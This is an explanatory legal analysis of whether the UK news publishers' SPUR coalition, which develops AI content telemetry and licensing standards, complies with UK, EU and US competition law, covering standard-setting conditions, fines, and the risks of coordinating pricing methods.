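# Competition law and the SPUR coalition: may rival UK publishers set AI licensing standards together?

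## What SPUR does and which competition rules apply to it

The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) is a non-profit group of news publishers that develops common standards for how artificial intelligence (AI) companies use journalism and pay for it. Five British news organisations founded it in February 2026: the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph. They compete with one another for audiences, and increasingly for licence fees from the same few AI companies. Their coalition therefore raises the old question of when competition law allows rivals to act together towards a common customer.

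UK law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows rivals to cooperate in other ways. Whether an agreement restricts competition depends mostly on its subject. Five publishers that agree on a common format for usage reports can still undercut each other. If they agree on a price, or agree that none of them will sell until the customer pays more, the customer can no longer seek a better offer from another publisher in the group. Much of what SPUR might do lies between these two cases. Public reports up to early December 2026 show no regulator or AI company challenging the coalition, so nobody has yet tested whether its work restricts competition.

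### From five founders to more than 80 members

The idea goes back to June 2025, when Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, told a media conference that the industry would benefit from a kind of NATO for news. He complained that each publisher was spending more every year on keeping out scrapers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. The heads of the Guardian and the Telegraph spoke at the same event, and on 26 February 2026 all three joined their counterparts at the BBC and Sky News in an open letter announcing SPUR (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news giants form 'NATO for news' group to control AI scraping*). In it, they objected that AI companies had copied the industry's reporting and archives with no common standards for permission or payment.

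SPUR lists six areas of work: shared industry standards, easier licensing, tools to protect intellectual property, access to content through channels that have cleared the rights, a review of existing infrastructure, and transparency. Most of this work is technical, but a competition lawyer would question the phrase "responsible licensing frameworks" in the mission statement, because it could mean either a machine-readable way for each publisher to state its own terms or the terms themselves.

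SPUR grew quickly. The Belgian group Mediahuis became the sixth founding member, and in June SPUR announced 30 more members, which took it to 36 publishers and affiliated organisations. They included CMA Media, a French press group unconnected to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator. The Associated Press, the American news agency, joined as a founding member in July. At least 40 more members joined on 12 October, including the New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist. SPUR then had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). In November DMGT, the owner of the Daily Mail, took a seat on the board, according to Owen's *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (2026).

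Tobitt (2026), in *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion*, described four tiers of membership. Founding members, a label that SPUR also gives to some later arrivals, pay higher fees and sit on the board. Below them are standard members, associate members (who pay a nominal fee) and affiliates (mostly trade bodies). The founders provided all the funding at first, and membership fees now add to it. In the summer of 2026 the coalition still had no legal personality, though the Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards* described the legal framework as close to final.

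SPUR's governance and reach both matter to the legal analysis. The people who steer it work for competing publishers. At least eight publishers sat on the board after DMGT joined, and six of them are large news organisations based in Britain. The number of direct members understates the coalition's reach because some are trade bodies with members of their own. Granger (2026), in *AI doesn't adhere to borders*, noted that the Independent Community News Network, one of the October recruits, represents 120 small publishers, and Japan's national newspaper association joined at the same time. A broad membership makes a technical standard more useful, but it would also leave an AI company with fewer other publishers to license from if the coalition moved from setting standards to setting terms of sale.

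### The limits SPUR has set itself

SPUR says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it is "not a collective licensing organisation", meaning a body that licenses many rights holders' works together and shares out the fees. It says its job is to recommend standards and define best practice, and promises that members will keep "full autonomy over their own commercial relationships". At its launch it also said it did not intend to set prices, but left room to take a view on which charging structures work best. In October, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeated that members still make their own deals.

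Their behaviour fits that account, since they differ too much over whom to sell to and whom to sue to look like a single seller. The Guardian and the Financial Times had each signed deals with OpenAI and Google before SPUR existed, while the BBC and the Telegraph had not signed any. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and licensed its work to Amazon in May 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Press Gazette, the trade title that publishes Tobitt's reports, is itself an associate member of SPUR.

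The disclaimer would count as evidence, but it would not be a defence. The CMA would also look at minutes, emails, conduct and members' public statements about their purpose, some of which are less careful than the FAQ page. Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, told an industry congress in June that SPUR was not arguing for collective licensing because it would "minimise the outcome", and that the coalition wanted to maximise the outcome for everyone. The natural reading is that McCabe was rejecting joint selling, but a barrister acting for an AI company would still quote the second part against SPUR. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* went further and described the logic as dozens of publishers "moving in lockstep on blocks, telemetry and licensing standards". That was the journalist's interpretation of the strategy, not a decision SPUR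 had announced.

By the summer the coalition had held discussions with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and Granger wrote that the smallest titles are now represented in discussions with AI companies. Discussing how a chatbot should report its use of an article is ordinary standards work, but discussing what the chatbot's owner should pay would be joint bargaining, in which competitors negotiate price or terms with a customer as a group. Nothing in the public accounts of these talks suggests that they have gone that far.

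### What AI companies take from publishers

AI companies use journalism in two main ways, and publishers can sell permission for either. The first, training, is using text to build or adjust a model. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers expose a neural network, made of connected layers of simple computing units, to billions of examples, from which it forms a statistical representation of language and ideas. An article goes in once, along with a vast amount of other text, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much that article contributed to a given answer.

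Grounding happens later, when somebody asks a question and the system fetches current text to base its answer on. Digiday separates the steps: the system retrieves an article, relies on it as evidence, may cite it, may display part of it, and the user may then click through. A computer can count each step, so SPUR's first product, the Content Telemetry Standard of October 2026, specifies how to report them.

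A licence gives permission for one or both of these uses, usually in return for money. The New York Times's agreement with Amazon, for instance, covers both displaying summaries and short excerpts in products such as the Alexa voice assistant and training Amazon's models.

An agreement among publishers would probably remove more competition in grounding than in training. A developer training a model wants as much varied text as it can get, so one newspaper's archive adds to another's more than it replaces it. For grounding, if five outlets have reported the same resignation, an AI system may need only one or two reliable accounts, so the five compete with each other. If they agreed on terms, the AI company would lose a choice it now has. Exclusive stories and specialist coverage are harder to replace, and a regulator would have to examine the actual market before relying on this distinction.

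Whether UK law requires a developer to hold a licence depends, in December 2026, largely on where the copying takes place. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives owners control over copying in the UK, and its exception for computer analysis of text covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trained a commercial model in Britain on newspaper articles would ordinarily need permission. Many models, however, come from elsewhere. In the leading case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, but by trial accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Getty therefore abandoned its training claim, and Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reported that the judge later had the court's order record that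 there had been no ruling on it. Getty still claimed secondary infringement, the liability of a business that imports or deals in an infringing copy. It argued that the model was such a copy because making it in the UK would have infringed, as *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explained. The High Court rejected that argument on 4 November 2025. The judge, quoted in Tobitt (2025), allowed an appeal on a point with "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models, and Hogan Lovells list that appeal as pending. It will not settle every question, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. The government's March 2026 report dropped its earlier preference for a broad exception with an opt-out for owners, postponed reform, and proposed no intervention in the licensing market. Grounding raises separate issues, since the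 copying may happen in the UK when a user asks a question and the answer may reproduce a publisher's wording, though copyright does not protect the facts in a story. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini system, as Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported, but that opinion concerns EU law and does not bind a British judge.

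This uncertainty gives publishers a reason to want allies, but it does not relax the competition rules. Copyright lets each owner decide whether to license and at what price, but does not give owners the right to make that decision as a group.

### The Chapter I prohibition

The main UK rule is the Chapter I prohibition, in section 2 of the Competition Act 1998. It bans agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices if they may affect trade within the UK and have the object or effect of preventing, restricting or distorting competition there. The Act's first example is fixing prices "or any other trading conditions", so a shared clause on how long an AI company may store an article could raise a problem even if the publishers never discussed money.

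An undertaking is any body that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form or funding. The BBC gets most of its income from the television licence fee, but it is an undertaking like the other publishers when it offers its journalism to AI companies for payment.

In competition law, an "agreement" need not be written or binding, and an informal understanding is enough. A concerted practice is looser still. It arises when competitors knowingly replace the risks of competing with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. Publishers who independently decide to adopt the same policy have neither made an agreement nor engaged in a concerted practice.

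The third category, a decision by an association, fits SPUR best. It covers a trade body's constitution and binding rules, and it can also cover a recommendation that members are free to ignore, if the body issues it to coordinate their conduct in the market. So describing its standards as "recommended" helps SPUR on the question of harm but does not take the standards outside the Act. The delay in setting up a legal entity matters little, because until one exists the CMA could treat the same conduct as an agreement among the members.

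In a useful precedent from academic publishing, the trade association STM recommended a set of model open-access licences to its members in 2014. Katz (2014) objected that journals had been competing over how open their terms were, and that a common recommended licence might weaken that competition. Katz accepted that coordination among competitors is not illegal in itself, but added that antitrust law tends to treat rivals with suspicion when they claim that their joint action serves the public more than themselves. SPUR's published standard covers reporting, which is a safer subject than licence terms, but the comparison with STM would become much closer if the coalition went on to draft model terms.

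Once there is an agreement or decision, the CMA has to show that it restricts competition, either by object or by effect. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that the CMA need not prove any actual effect on the market. To decide whether an agreement is of this kind, a court looks at its content, its aims, and its legal and economic context. The standard examples are price fixing, sharing out customers and limiting supply. An agreement can be a restriction by object even if the parties had good motives, the plan failed or the customer was very powerful.

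Everything else is unlawful only if it restricts competition by effect. To establish this, the CMA must compare the market as it is, or is likely to become, with the market as it would have been without the agreement, and find an appreciable loss of competition. It must define the market, measure the parties' strength in it and assess what alternatives customers have. Agreements between competitors with a combined market share of 10% or less are usually treated as having no appreciable effect. SPUR should not rely on that threshold. The relevant market has not been settled, but on most definitions a group containing the BBC, Sky News and the owners of the Guardian, Telegraph, Financial Times and Daily Mail would exceed 10%, at least for British news.

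Most of the risk for a coalition like SPUR comes from the object category. A regulator with limited staff would find it hard to prove that a reporting format had harmed a market as young as AI licensing, but it would not have to prove harm if it found an email in which two publishers agreed a minimum fee.

An agreement that restricts competition in either way may still be lawful under the section 9 exemption, which depends on the agreement's benefits. Some joint action hardly engages the prohibition. Rivals may generally lobby together for a change in the law, because Parliament, not the lobbyists, then decides what the customer must do. For example, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that news executives and editors asked the Prime Minister in October 2026 to back an AI transparency bill. The protection for lobbying does not cover any side arrangement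 on prices that the same people make.

### What a breach would cost

The CMA can fine an undertaking up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. If an association breaks the rules through its members' activities, the limit is 10% of the combined worldwide turnover of the members active in the affected market, so a non-profit association's small budget does not cap the fine. Fines can be lower than these limits because the CMA starts its calculation with a firm's sales in the market concerned, and most publishers still earn only modest income from AI licensing. However, the CMA can increase the fine to make it a deterrent. The offending terms are also void, so no member could enforce them against another.

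Anyone who loses money because of an infringement can sue for damages, usually in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. In SPUR's case, the likely claimant would be an AI company claiming it had overpaid for a licence. If the CMA had already found an infringement, the claimant could rely on that finding and would have to prove only causation and loss. In a cartel case, the law presumes that the cartel caused some harm, and its members are generally jointly liable, so one publisher could have to pay the damages owed by all of them.

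Individuals also face penalties, and a court can disqualify a director for up to 15 years. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, it is a crime to agree that competing businesses will fix prices, limit supply, share out markets or rig bids, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors no longer have to prove dishonesty, but defendants have a defence if they did not intend to hide the arrangement from customers or from the CMA. SPUR publishes its standards and consults on them openly, which would help its executives use this defence. It would help their employers much less, because the Chapter I prohibition applies to open agreements as well as secret ones. Convictions have been rare, and nothing SPUR has announced resembles the conduct the offence covers.

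### Why EU and US law apply too

Competition law generally applies where an agreement has its effects, so foreign competition law can apply to SPUR even though it is based in London. Since January 2025, the UK prohibition has also covered agreements carried out abroad that are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within the UK. The EU and the US take broadly similar approaches.

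The equivalent EU rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Chapter I prohibition is closely modelled on it, and fines have the same 10% ceiling. SPUR has members in Belgium, France, Finland, Austria and the Netherlands, among other countries, and a common licensing policy could clearly affect trade between those countries. Since Brexit, the European Commission and the CMA can investigate the same agreement at the same time, and clearance from one does not bind the other.

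American law may matter more in practice. The Associated Press, the New York Times and The Atlantic are members, and most of the big buyers are American companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing between competitors outright, under the per se rule, and weigh the harms and benefits of most other cooperation. A successful private claimant recovers three times its loss, and an individual convicted of a criminal violation can go to prison for up to ten years. The Justice Department, which brings the criminal cases, has already taken OpenAI's side in one copyright dispute by arguing that training on publishers' work can be fair use, as Stanciuc noted. That argument did not concern SPUR, but given its membership, the coalition would still be wise to design its rules for the strictest of the three systems.

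### The order of judgement

Asking whether SPUR as a whole is lawful would not get a lawyer very far. A sound technical standard does not excuse a price agreement made in the same meeting, and suspicion about the second is no reason to condemn the first. The conduct needs judging piece by piece, in roughly this order:

1. The shared technical standard, which is the main thing SPUR has actually produced. It depends on whether the standard is open to everyone affected and whether members and AI companies are free to ignore it.
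2. Discussion of prices and confidential terms, including SPUR's views on how AI companies should be charged. The risk of a restriction by object is highest here.
3. Decisions to block AI companies' software, refuse a licence or go to court. A publisher may normally take these alone; an agreement to take them together could be a collective boycott.
4. The benefits of cooperation, which the section 9 exemption brings in only for conduct that restricts competition in the first place.
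5. Other routes to payment, for publishers who want more than SPUR can safely give them: a collective licensing body, a legal exemption for joint bargaining, and the CMA's powers over Google.

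## Checking whether the shared technical standard is open and voluntary

SPUR published version 1.0 of its Content Telemetry Standard on 2 October 2026 and called it a "market first", according to Granger's *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard* (2026). Telemetry here means measurements that an AI system automatically sends back to show a publisher what happened to the publisher's articles after the system collected them. Anyone can read the specification on the code-sharing site GitHub. It does not value articles or calculate payments, so it belongs to the part of SPUR's work that competition law treats most leniently. But that treatment has conditions, and SPUR's public documents do not show that all of them are met.

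### What an AI system would report

A publisher's server records each request for a page but nothing that happens afterwards. AI systems keep copies, and the media journalist Ulrike Langer explained in July 2026 that a system could use a stored article a thousand times while the publisher's log showed a single visit months earlier.

The standard divides an article's path through an AI system into five events. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a minister resigned. The system fetches 30 articles, and each fetch counts as a retrieval, even if the text comes from a stored copy. It then loads three of them into the material it will answer from, which is grounding. The answer credits two of the three (citation) and shows an extract from one (presentation, which the June draft called display). If the user then clicks through, copies the passage or shares it, that is engagement. The other 27 articles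 would produce only retrieval reports.

Each report is a short structured message that gives the type of event and the address of the article. It can include more, such as how much of the text the system loaded. But an AI company can choose among several levels of detail, and the lowest reveals only which content was involved.

SPUR sets out its own requirements in a separate document, the *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*. Under the June 2026 preview, an AI company earns the label "Compliant" if it sends a separate record of each event, in real time, to an address the publisher chooses, so a monthly total would not be enough. However, the company may conform at any reporting level, so it apparently need not cover all five events. The records can travel through an intermediary, which shows each publisher only the events for its own articles. Without that separation, the system would let rivals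 see each other's business with AI companies in real time.

The profile's passage on licences is the most important for competition law. The standard itself cannot make an AI company report anything, but a publisher can write into its licence that the company must report and at what level, and the profile supplies a machine-readable clause for this. The standard is therefore voluntary until a publisher makes it a condition of its licence, and the legal question will be whether that publisher made the decision alone.

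The reports also depend heavily on trust. Langer pointed out that only retrieval can be independently confirmed, by the publisher's own server. For the other four events, the publisher relies on the company that would be paying it. A digital signature would prove who sent a report, but not that it was true or complete. David Buttle, a co-founder of SPUR, told Langer that publishers should negotiate audit rights in their licences and let intermediaries do the checking. SPUR also planned a technical committee meeting on auditing for 15 October, as Abu-Fadel reported in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (2026).

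### The CMA's four conditions

The CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) describes a standardisation agreement as one that mainly defines technical or quality requirements for products, services or methods. A common reporting format fits that description. The CMA accepts that standards generally increase competition, because they lower costs and help different firms' products work together. With a common format, a new AI developer could write one piece of reporting software instead of one for each publisher.

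Standards can also harm competition in three main ways. Competitors who meet to write one may exchange sensitive information and stop competing on price. Once they have chosen a technology, alternatives may struggle to find customers. And a firm that needs the standard may be denied access, or get it only on prohibitive or discriminatory terms.

The CMA sets four conditions to guard against these harms. An agreement that satisfies all of them will not normally restrict competition:

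- Participation is unrestricted. All competitors in the markets that the standard affects can take part in choosing it, and the organisation allocates votes by objective, non-discriminatory rules. Otherwise a few firms could write the standard to suit themselves.
- The procedure is transparent. Outsiders can learn about planned, current and finished work in time to respond, so the owner of a rival technology can object before the choice is final.
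- Nobody has to comply. Firms can go on using and developing alternatives, and a poor standard can lose to a better one.
- Access is on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. This mainly concerns patents. Without it, a patent owner could wait until an industry depended on the standard and then demand an excessive royalty.

A standard that fails one of these conditions may still be lawful. The CMA would look at its effects, including how much of the market uses it and whether alternatives exist. For now, SPUR would have a good argument that its standard has little effect, since no AI company had publicly committed to it when it came out. That argument will weaken if the standard succeeds, and the CMA considers likely effects as well as actual ones.

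The conditions do not protect a standard that competitors use as part of a wider plan to exclude others. The CMA regards using a standard this way as a restriction by object. Its guidance covers a trade association that sets a standard and then presses other firms not to sell products that don't meet it.

A publisher that meets every condition in the CMA's guidance still gets less protection than it might expect. *Positive Collaborations* (Bar-Isaac and Withers, 2026) places such guidance among the "softer" ways of encouraging competitors to cooperate, with less legal force than a binding exemption. If an AI company sued SPUR's members, a tribunal would hear the case and could interpret the law differently from the CMA.

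### Who can join and who can vote

Almost any news publisher can join the SPUR Coalition, and it would be hard to argue that its fees keep small titles out. It admits organisations anywhere in the world "whose primary activity is the creation of original journalism", and small publishers can pay a nominal associate fee or take part through a trade body. EANA's *European Alliance of News Agencies Joins the SPUR Coalition as Affiliate Member* (2026), for example, promises the alliance's 33 agencies discounted membership and representation in standard-setting. Blog Preston, a local news site in the north of England, joined in the same month as the New York Times.

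Members do not all have the same influence, because board seats go with the higher founding fee. Many technical consortia sell board seats in a similar way. But the CMA's condition also covers votes, and the public documents do not explain whether standard and associate members vote on the specification, how SPUR fills its technical committee, or whether the board can overrule that committee. They also do not give the amount of each fee. If the board has the final word, a local publisher that would prefer a simpler format can only request one.

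OpenAttribution, a separate non-profit that develops a similar standard, has gone further by giving each member one vote and having a technical committee independent of the board own the specification. SPUR does not have to copy that model, because the CMA asks for objective rules, not equal votes. But it does need rules it can show to a regulator, and the obvious time to publish them is when it completes its legal framework.

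The journalism rule bars AI companies from membership, but SPUR has offered them places on a new AI Licensing Advisory Board, which Abu-Fadel described as an invitation-only group of about 20. SPUR invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but none had confirmed by early October. Google said only that it "frequently" engages with SPUR and other associations. According to the announcement, quoted in Sweeting's *Controlling the Machines* (2026), the board will bring together firms that build the technical infrastructure and firms that license journalism or plan to, to ensure that the standards are "shaped and agreed by the ecosystem that will run on them".

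The word "agreed" suggests more power than an advisory board normally has. If publishers can adopt a change over the objections of every AI company on the board, those companies are only being consulted. A small AI developer may not even be consulted, because SPUR chooses whom to invite.

Whether this breaches the participation condition depends on which market the CMA considers. In the market for licensing journalism, the competitors are publishers, and they can join. AI companies are their customers, and the condition does not give customers a vote. But the standard also affects the market for technology that measures how AI systems use content. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, has acknowledged that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are introducing their own forms of usage reporting, which makes them competitors in this second market. A measurement start-up would also be a competitor, but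 neither it nor those three companies could join SPUR as a full member. This is probably the weakest point in SPUR's case. However, the CMA accepts that an organisation can reduce the harm of limited participation by keeping outsiders informed and consulting them during the work, so much depends on how SPUR ran its consultation.

### How open the drafting was

SPUR handled the consultation on its draft standard well. It published the draft on 12 June 2026 and invited comments from "publishers, platforms, model labs and developers alike" (Tobitt, *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content*, 2026). It extended the deadline from 10 July to 24 July, which gave people six weeks to respond. Microsoft and Fastly, a company that helps websites deliver their pages, attended a feedback event in London.

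The final version differs from the draft in ways that suggest SPUR used some of the comments. It now covers images, video and audio as well as text, and it works more easily with C2PA, a standard for recording where a piece of media came from. According to Springer, OpenAI knew about the draft but did not comment. That does not count against SPUR, since the condition requires only an opportunity to respond.

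Public accounts of the process include little about which objections SPUR rejected or who approved the final text. A short published reply to the main comments would fill that gap, and would be useful evidence if a rival measurement firm later complained of being ignored. The same openness should apply to the work on auditing, where outsiders may have more at stake.

### Whether members can use something else

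SPUR describes its standards as recommended, and no public document requires members to adopt the telemetry standard or demand it from AI companies. The European Publishers Council's *EPC joins the SPUR Coalition* refers to licensing only "where publishers choose to license their content". Large publishers can also stay outside SPUR. Le Monde has signed licences with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, and its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, asked in June what SPUR could add to those direct relationships.

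The CMA warns that innovation can suffer when a standards body obliges its members to use its standard exclusively. Nothing public suggests that SPUR does this, though only the membership agreement could confirm it. The design of SPUR's standard also suggests that it isn't meant to be exclusive. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the best-known neighbouring standard, lets a publisher state in machine-readable form how AI systems may use its site and on what terms, while SPUR's standard reports what an AI system did with the content. A publisher can use both, and SPUR itself uses RSL as an example of how a licence can require telemetry. RSL also has a collective licensing arm, which raises different questions. CoMP, a set of protocols from the advertising industry's technical body, IAB Tech Lab, deals mainly with the stage before an AI system collects a page, so it overlaps only partly with SPUR's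 work.

The real alternatives to SPUR's standard are the AI companies' own reporting systems. An executive at the New York Times welcomed SPUR as a source of standards "not unilaterally set by tech platforms", as Tobitt reported in October. Publishers have good reason to want a say in how AI companies measure what they owe. But if Google offered usage reports in a different format and a member found them good enough, the no-obligation condition means the member must be free to accept them. SPUR can criticise Google's format in public and explain why its own is better, but it should not ask members to promise to reject Google's.

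### Whether small firms can get the standard and afford to use it

The specification is easy to obtain. SPUR describes the framework as open source, and the wider project has begun to attract other users, including OpenAttribution, which has drafted a separate profile of the same standard for online shopping. The licence terms matter more than the price. OpenAttribution's *Specifications* page places its own telemetry specification under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it without charge and includes a licence for the contributors' relevant patents. If SPUR's contributors give the same permission, they cannot later demand royalties from firms that have built the standard into their products. The licence would not bind patent owners who never contributed, and no standards body can remove that risk entirely.

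A free specification can still be expensive to follow, but the cost to publishers looks manageable. A small title needs a way to receive and read the reports, and an intermediary can do both. TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, which sell licensing and payment tools to publishers, have told SPUR that they plan to build the standard into their products. OpenAttribution runs a free service that requires only a small text file on the publisher's site, although it currently covers visits by AI systems and not what happens to the content afterwards.

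The standard is harder for small AI developers to meet. To be Compliant, a developer must create a record for every event and deliver it in real time to the address each publisher has chosen. A start-up with a few thousand users could not spread the cost over billions of answers, as Google could. The option to report at a lower level helps, and SPUR says it is building software to make adoption easier. The search services that supply small developers with web pages could also do some of the work, but they would know only what they had supplied, not what the user saw. SPUR does not appear to have published an estimate of the cost.

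The CMA's access condition is mainly about the terms on which a firm can obtain the standard, so high running costs would not breach it by themselves, but they would matter in an assessment of the standard's effects on competition. If most premium news required real-time reporting and only the largest AI companies could provide it, the standard would protect those companies from new competitors, which publishers would not want. A simpler tier for small developers, perhaps with daily batches of reports, would reduce this risk with little downside for anyone.

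Certification could create a similar problem. The CMA treats testing against a standard as a possible separate market, and the profile mentions "accreditation" without naming who would grant it. If SPUR approved a single auditor, or if its board decided which AI companies could use the Compliant label, publishers would be assessing their own customers. A system with independent auditors, published criteria and a right of appeal would be much easier to defend.

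### Standard contract terms

The CMA deals separately with standard terms of business, as the law firm CMS noted in *Collaborating with competitors?*. These are conditions of sale or purchase that a trade association or a group of competitors drafts for firms to use with their own customers. They save legal fees and make offers easier to compare, but they can make every seller's offer alike. Much as it does for technical standards, the CMA starts from the view that standard terms are unlikely to restrict competition if any competitor can help draft them, nobody has to use them and anyone can obtain them.

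Open and voluntary terms still need a closer look when they define the product itself. Insurance is the usual example, because the customer is buying the wording of the policy. Terms that are decisive in the customer's choice of supplier also need a closer look. Terms that directly influence the price, such as a recommended discount, are restrictions by object.

An AI licence resembles an insurance policy in that its terms determine what the buyer's purchase is worth. They set whether the AI company may use articles for training or only for grounding, how long it may keep a copy, and how much of an article it may show. If SPUR drafted a model licence that settled those terms and most members used it, those members would be offering AI companies the same product. That would be much riskier under competition law than the telemetry standard, even if SPUR called the licence optional. No such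 model licence has been publicly reported so far.

A model clause on reporting is safer because it affects only a small part of the bargain. Publishers can still compete on reporting, since a small title might waive it to win its first deal. The sample clause in SPUR's profile already specifies a reporting level and a privacy level. These values are only an illustration, but busy people often copy samples, so SPUR could add a note telling each publisher to choose its own.

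### How a lawful standard could become unlawful

If SPUR's board resolved that members would license only to AI developers that had adopted the standard, an AI company that preferred another format could no longer find a member willing to accept it. The standard would then be a means of enforcing a joint refusal to deal, which the CMA could treat as a restriction by object, even if the specification were still free to download and open to comment.

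Publishers can reach the same outcome lawfully, and from the outside it looks very similar. Buttle, who worked on the Financial Times's deal with OpenAI, told Langer that early agreements of that kind were not built around usage data. The newspaper might well decide to require usage reports in its next licence. That would be an ordinary commercial choice if it decided for its own reasons, without an understanding with the Guardian or the BBC. Dozens of publishers could separately make the same choice without breaking any rule, although an AI company would by then have little practical freedom to ignore the standard.

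That makes careless statements dangerous. Buttle also told Langer that AI companies that refuse to report usage will probably not get "the most valuable IP on the internet". This is unobjectionable as a forecast of what individual publishers will want. But if emails later showed that members had promised one another not to license their content without usage reporting, a claimant would present his statement as an announcement of that plan.

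SPUR could drift into an agreement without a board resolution by making a telemetry clause a condition of membership, circulating a list of members who had licensed non-compliant developers, or asking members to report exceptions so that others could follow up. Each would put pressure on a publisher that wanted to make its own deal. The standard could also stop being purely technical. Buttle has argued that usage should become the basic unit of value in this market, and a future version that attached a price or a fixed weighting to each event would introduce price coordination.

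Sweeting approvingly compares SPUR's ambition with the DVD. Hollywood studios controlled the licence for the encryption on their discs, so manufacturers that wanted their machines to play Hollywood films had to accept the studios' design conditions. SPUR's standard has no such technical control, and an AI system can read an unprotected news page without sending a report. Publishers could enforce reporting only by withholding their articles from companies that do not report, and each would have to decide independently whether to do so.

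## Keeping prices and confidential terms out of the discussions

SPUR comes closest to the limits of competition law on the question of what publishers should charge for. At its launch, it ruled out setting prices but not taking a view on how charges are structured. Tobitt's example was the choice between pay-per-crawl, a charge each time a program collects a page, and pay-per-inference, a charge each time an AI system uses the content to produce an answer. SPUR also hoped to influence how content marketplaces make that choice, including one Microsoft was piloting and one Amazon was planning.

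SPUR does not appear to have adopted an official preference since then, but one of the people who run it has a clear one.

### The argument for charging by use

In June 2026 David Buttle said that usage "needs to be the fundamental unit of value in the market", according to Tobitt. Buttle compared it to the impression, the digital advertising unit for one showing of an advert. AI companies increasingly work from stored copies, so Buttle wanted to count the times they use an article for grounding and then show it to a user in a form that could replace a visit to the publisher's site. Without that count, Buttle said, "you're not going to be able to set the price", and publishers would probably lose money as they had in search and social media. Buttle called it a norm that "we need to establish in the market".

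Most of this passage argues for better measurement. Nobody can price what they can't count, and the "you" who sets the price most naturally means each publisher separately. But Buttle helps lead a coalition of competitors, and was describing how the whole market ought to charge, partly so that the coalition's members would earn more. If SPUR ever recommended charging by use, an AI company could quote the passage as evidence of SPUR's aims.

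Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, has put the point more safely. By Abu-Fadel's account, Springer said publishers could use the data as a starting point for licensing discussions, which leaves each publisher to decide what the data is worth. Alessandro De Zanche, a former News UK executive, told Digiday that SPUR differs from earlier publisher alliances because it is built around permission, not price. That fairly describes SPUR's published work, but De Zanche's idea of permission included the terms on which AI companies may use content, and competitors may not fix those together either.

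### What the charging method changes

An invented example shows how much depends on the method. Suppose that in one month AI systems collect 1 million pages from a national newspaper and use them 50 million times, because many people ask about the same news. They also collect 1 million pages from a specialist publisher, but use each page only twice on average.

| Illustrative figures | Pages collected | Uses in answers | Income at £0.01 per collection | Income at £0.001 per use |
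|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 1 million | 50 million | £10,000 | £50,000 |
| Specialist publisher | 1 million | 2 million | £10,000 | £2,000 |

The newspaper earns five times as much if it charges per use instead of per collection, even at a tenth of the rate, while the specialist publisher loses four-fifths of its income. The rate also matters, since at £0.0002 per use the newspaper would again earn £10,000. So does the definition of a use. If only a fifth of the newspaper's 50 million uses put any of its text on a user's screen, and it charged only for those, it would also earn £10,000 at £0.001 each.

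Publishers therefore have different interests in how AI companies pay, and they can compete on it. If most newspapers want payment by use, another can win the customer by offering a flat fee. Payment schemes already vary. Creative Commons' *Pay to Crawl Issue Brief* (2025) lists schemes from Cloudflare, Valyu, ProRata, RSL and TollBit. Cloudflare expects that a publisher might want to charge different rates for different types of content, and has raised the possibility of basing prices on how many users an AI application has. Langer reported that Le Monde's licences guarantee a minimum payment. Google is testing payments for publishers' contributions to AI answers. If AI companies prefer to pay that way, charging by use could spread without any agreement among publishers.

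### From a common count to a common rate

Agreeing how to count uses is the safest thing publishers could do together, because it leaves them free to compete on price. In advertising, for example, industry bodies define what counts as an impression, but advertisers can still choose to pay per click, per sale or a fixed fee. SPUR's telemetry standard provides a similar count, and a lawyer would judge it by the conditions for standardisation agreements.

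A recommended charging method is harder to classify. If SPUR advised members to charge per use, each would still choose its own rate and could ignore the advice. That is not price fixing in the ordinary sense, and the CMA would probably have to examine its effects. But the advice could easily amount to a decision by an association, and it would concern a matter on which publishers now compete. The legal risk would depend heavily on the reason SPUR gave. If SPUR said that collections no longer measure use because AI companies keep copies, customers could test that claim and might even agree. If it said that publishers would earn more, the advice would look suspect. SPUR could avoid most of the difficulty by publishing a comparison of the main methods, with the drawbacks of each for publishers and AI companies, without recommending one.

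If members bound themselves to charge only by use, an AI company could no longer get a fixed annual bill from any of them. Le Monde could not have signed its guaranteed-minimum deals on those terms. The CMA would probably treat this agreement as a restriction by object, since its description of a cartel includes coordination of "other trading conditions", expressly including conditions about intellectual property. The members might argue that the CMA should have to prove harmful effects because they had fixed no amount, but this is not a strong argument.

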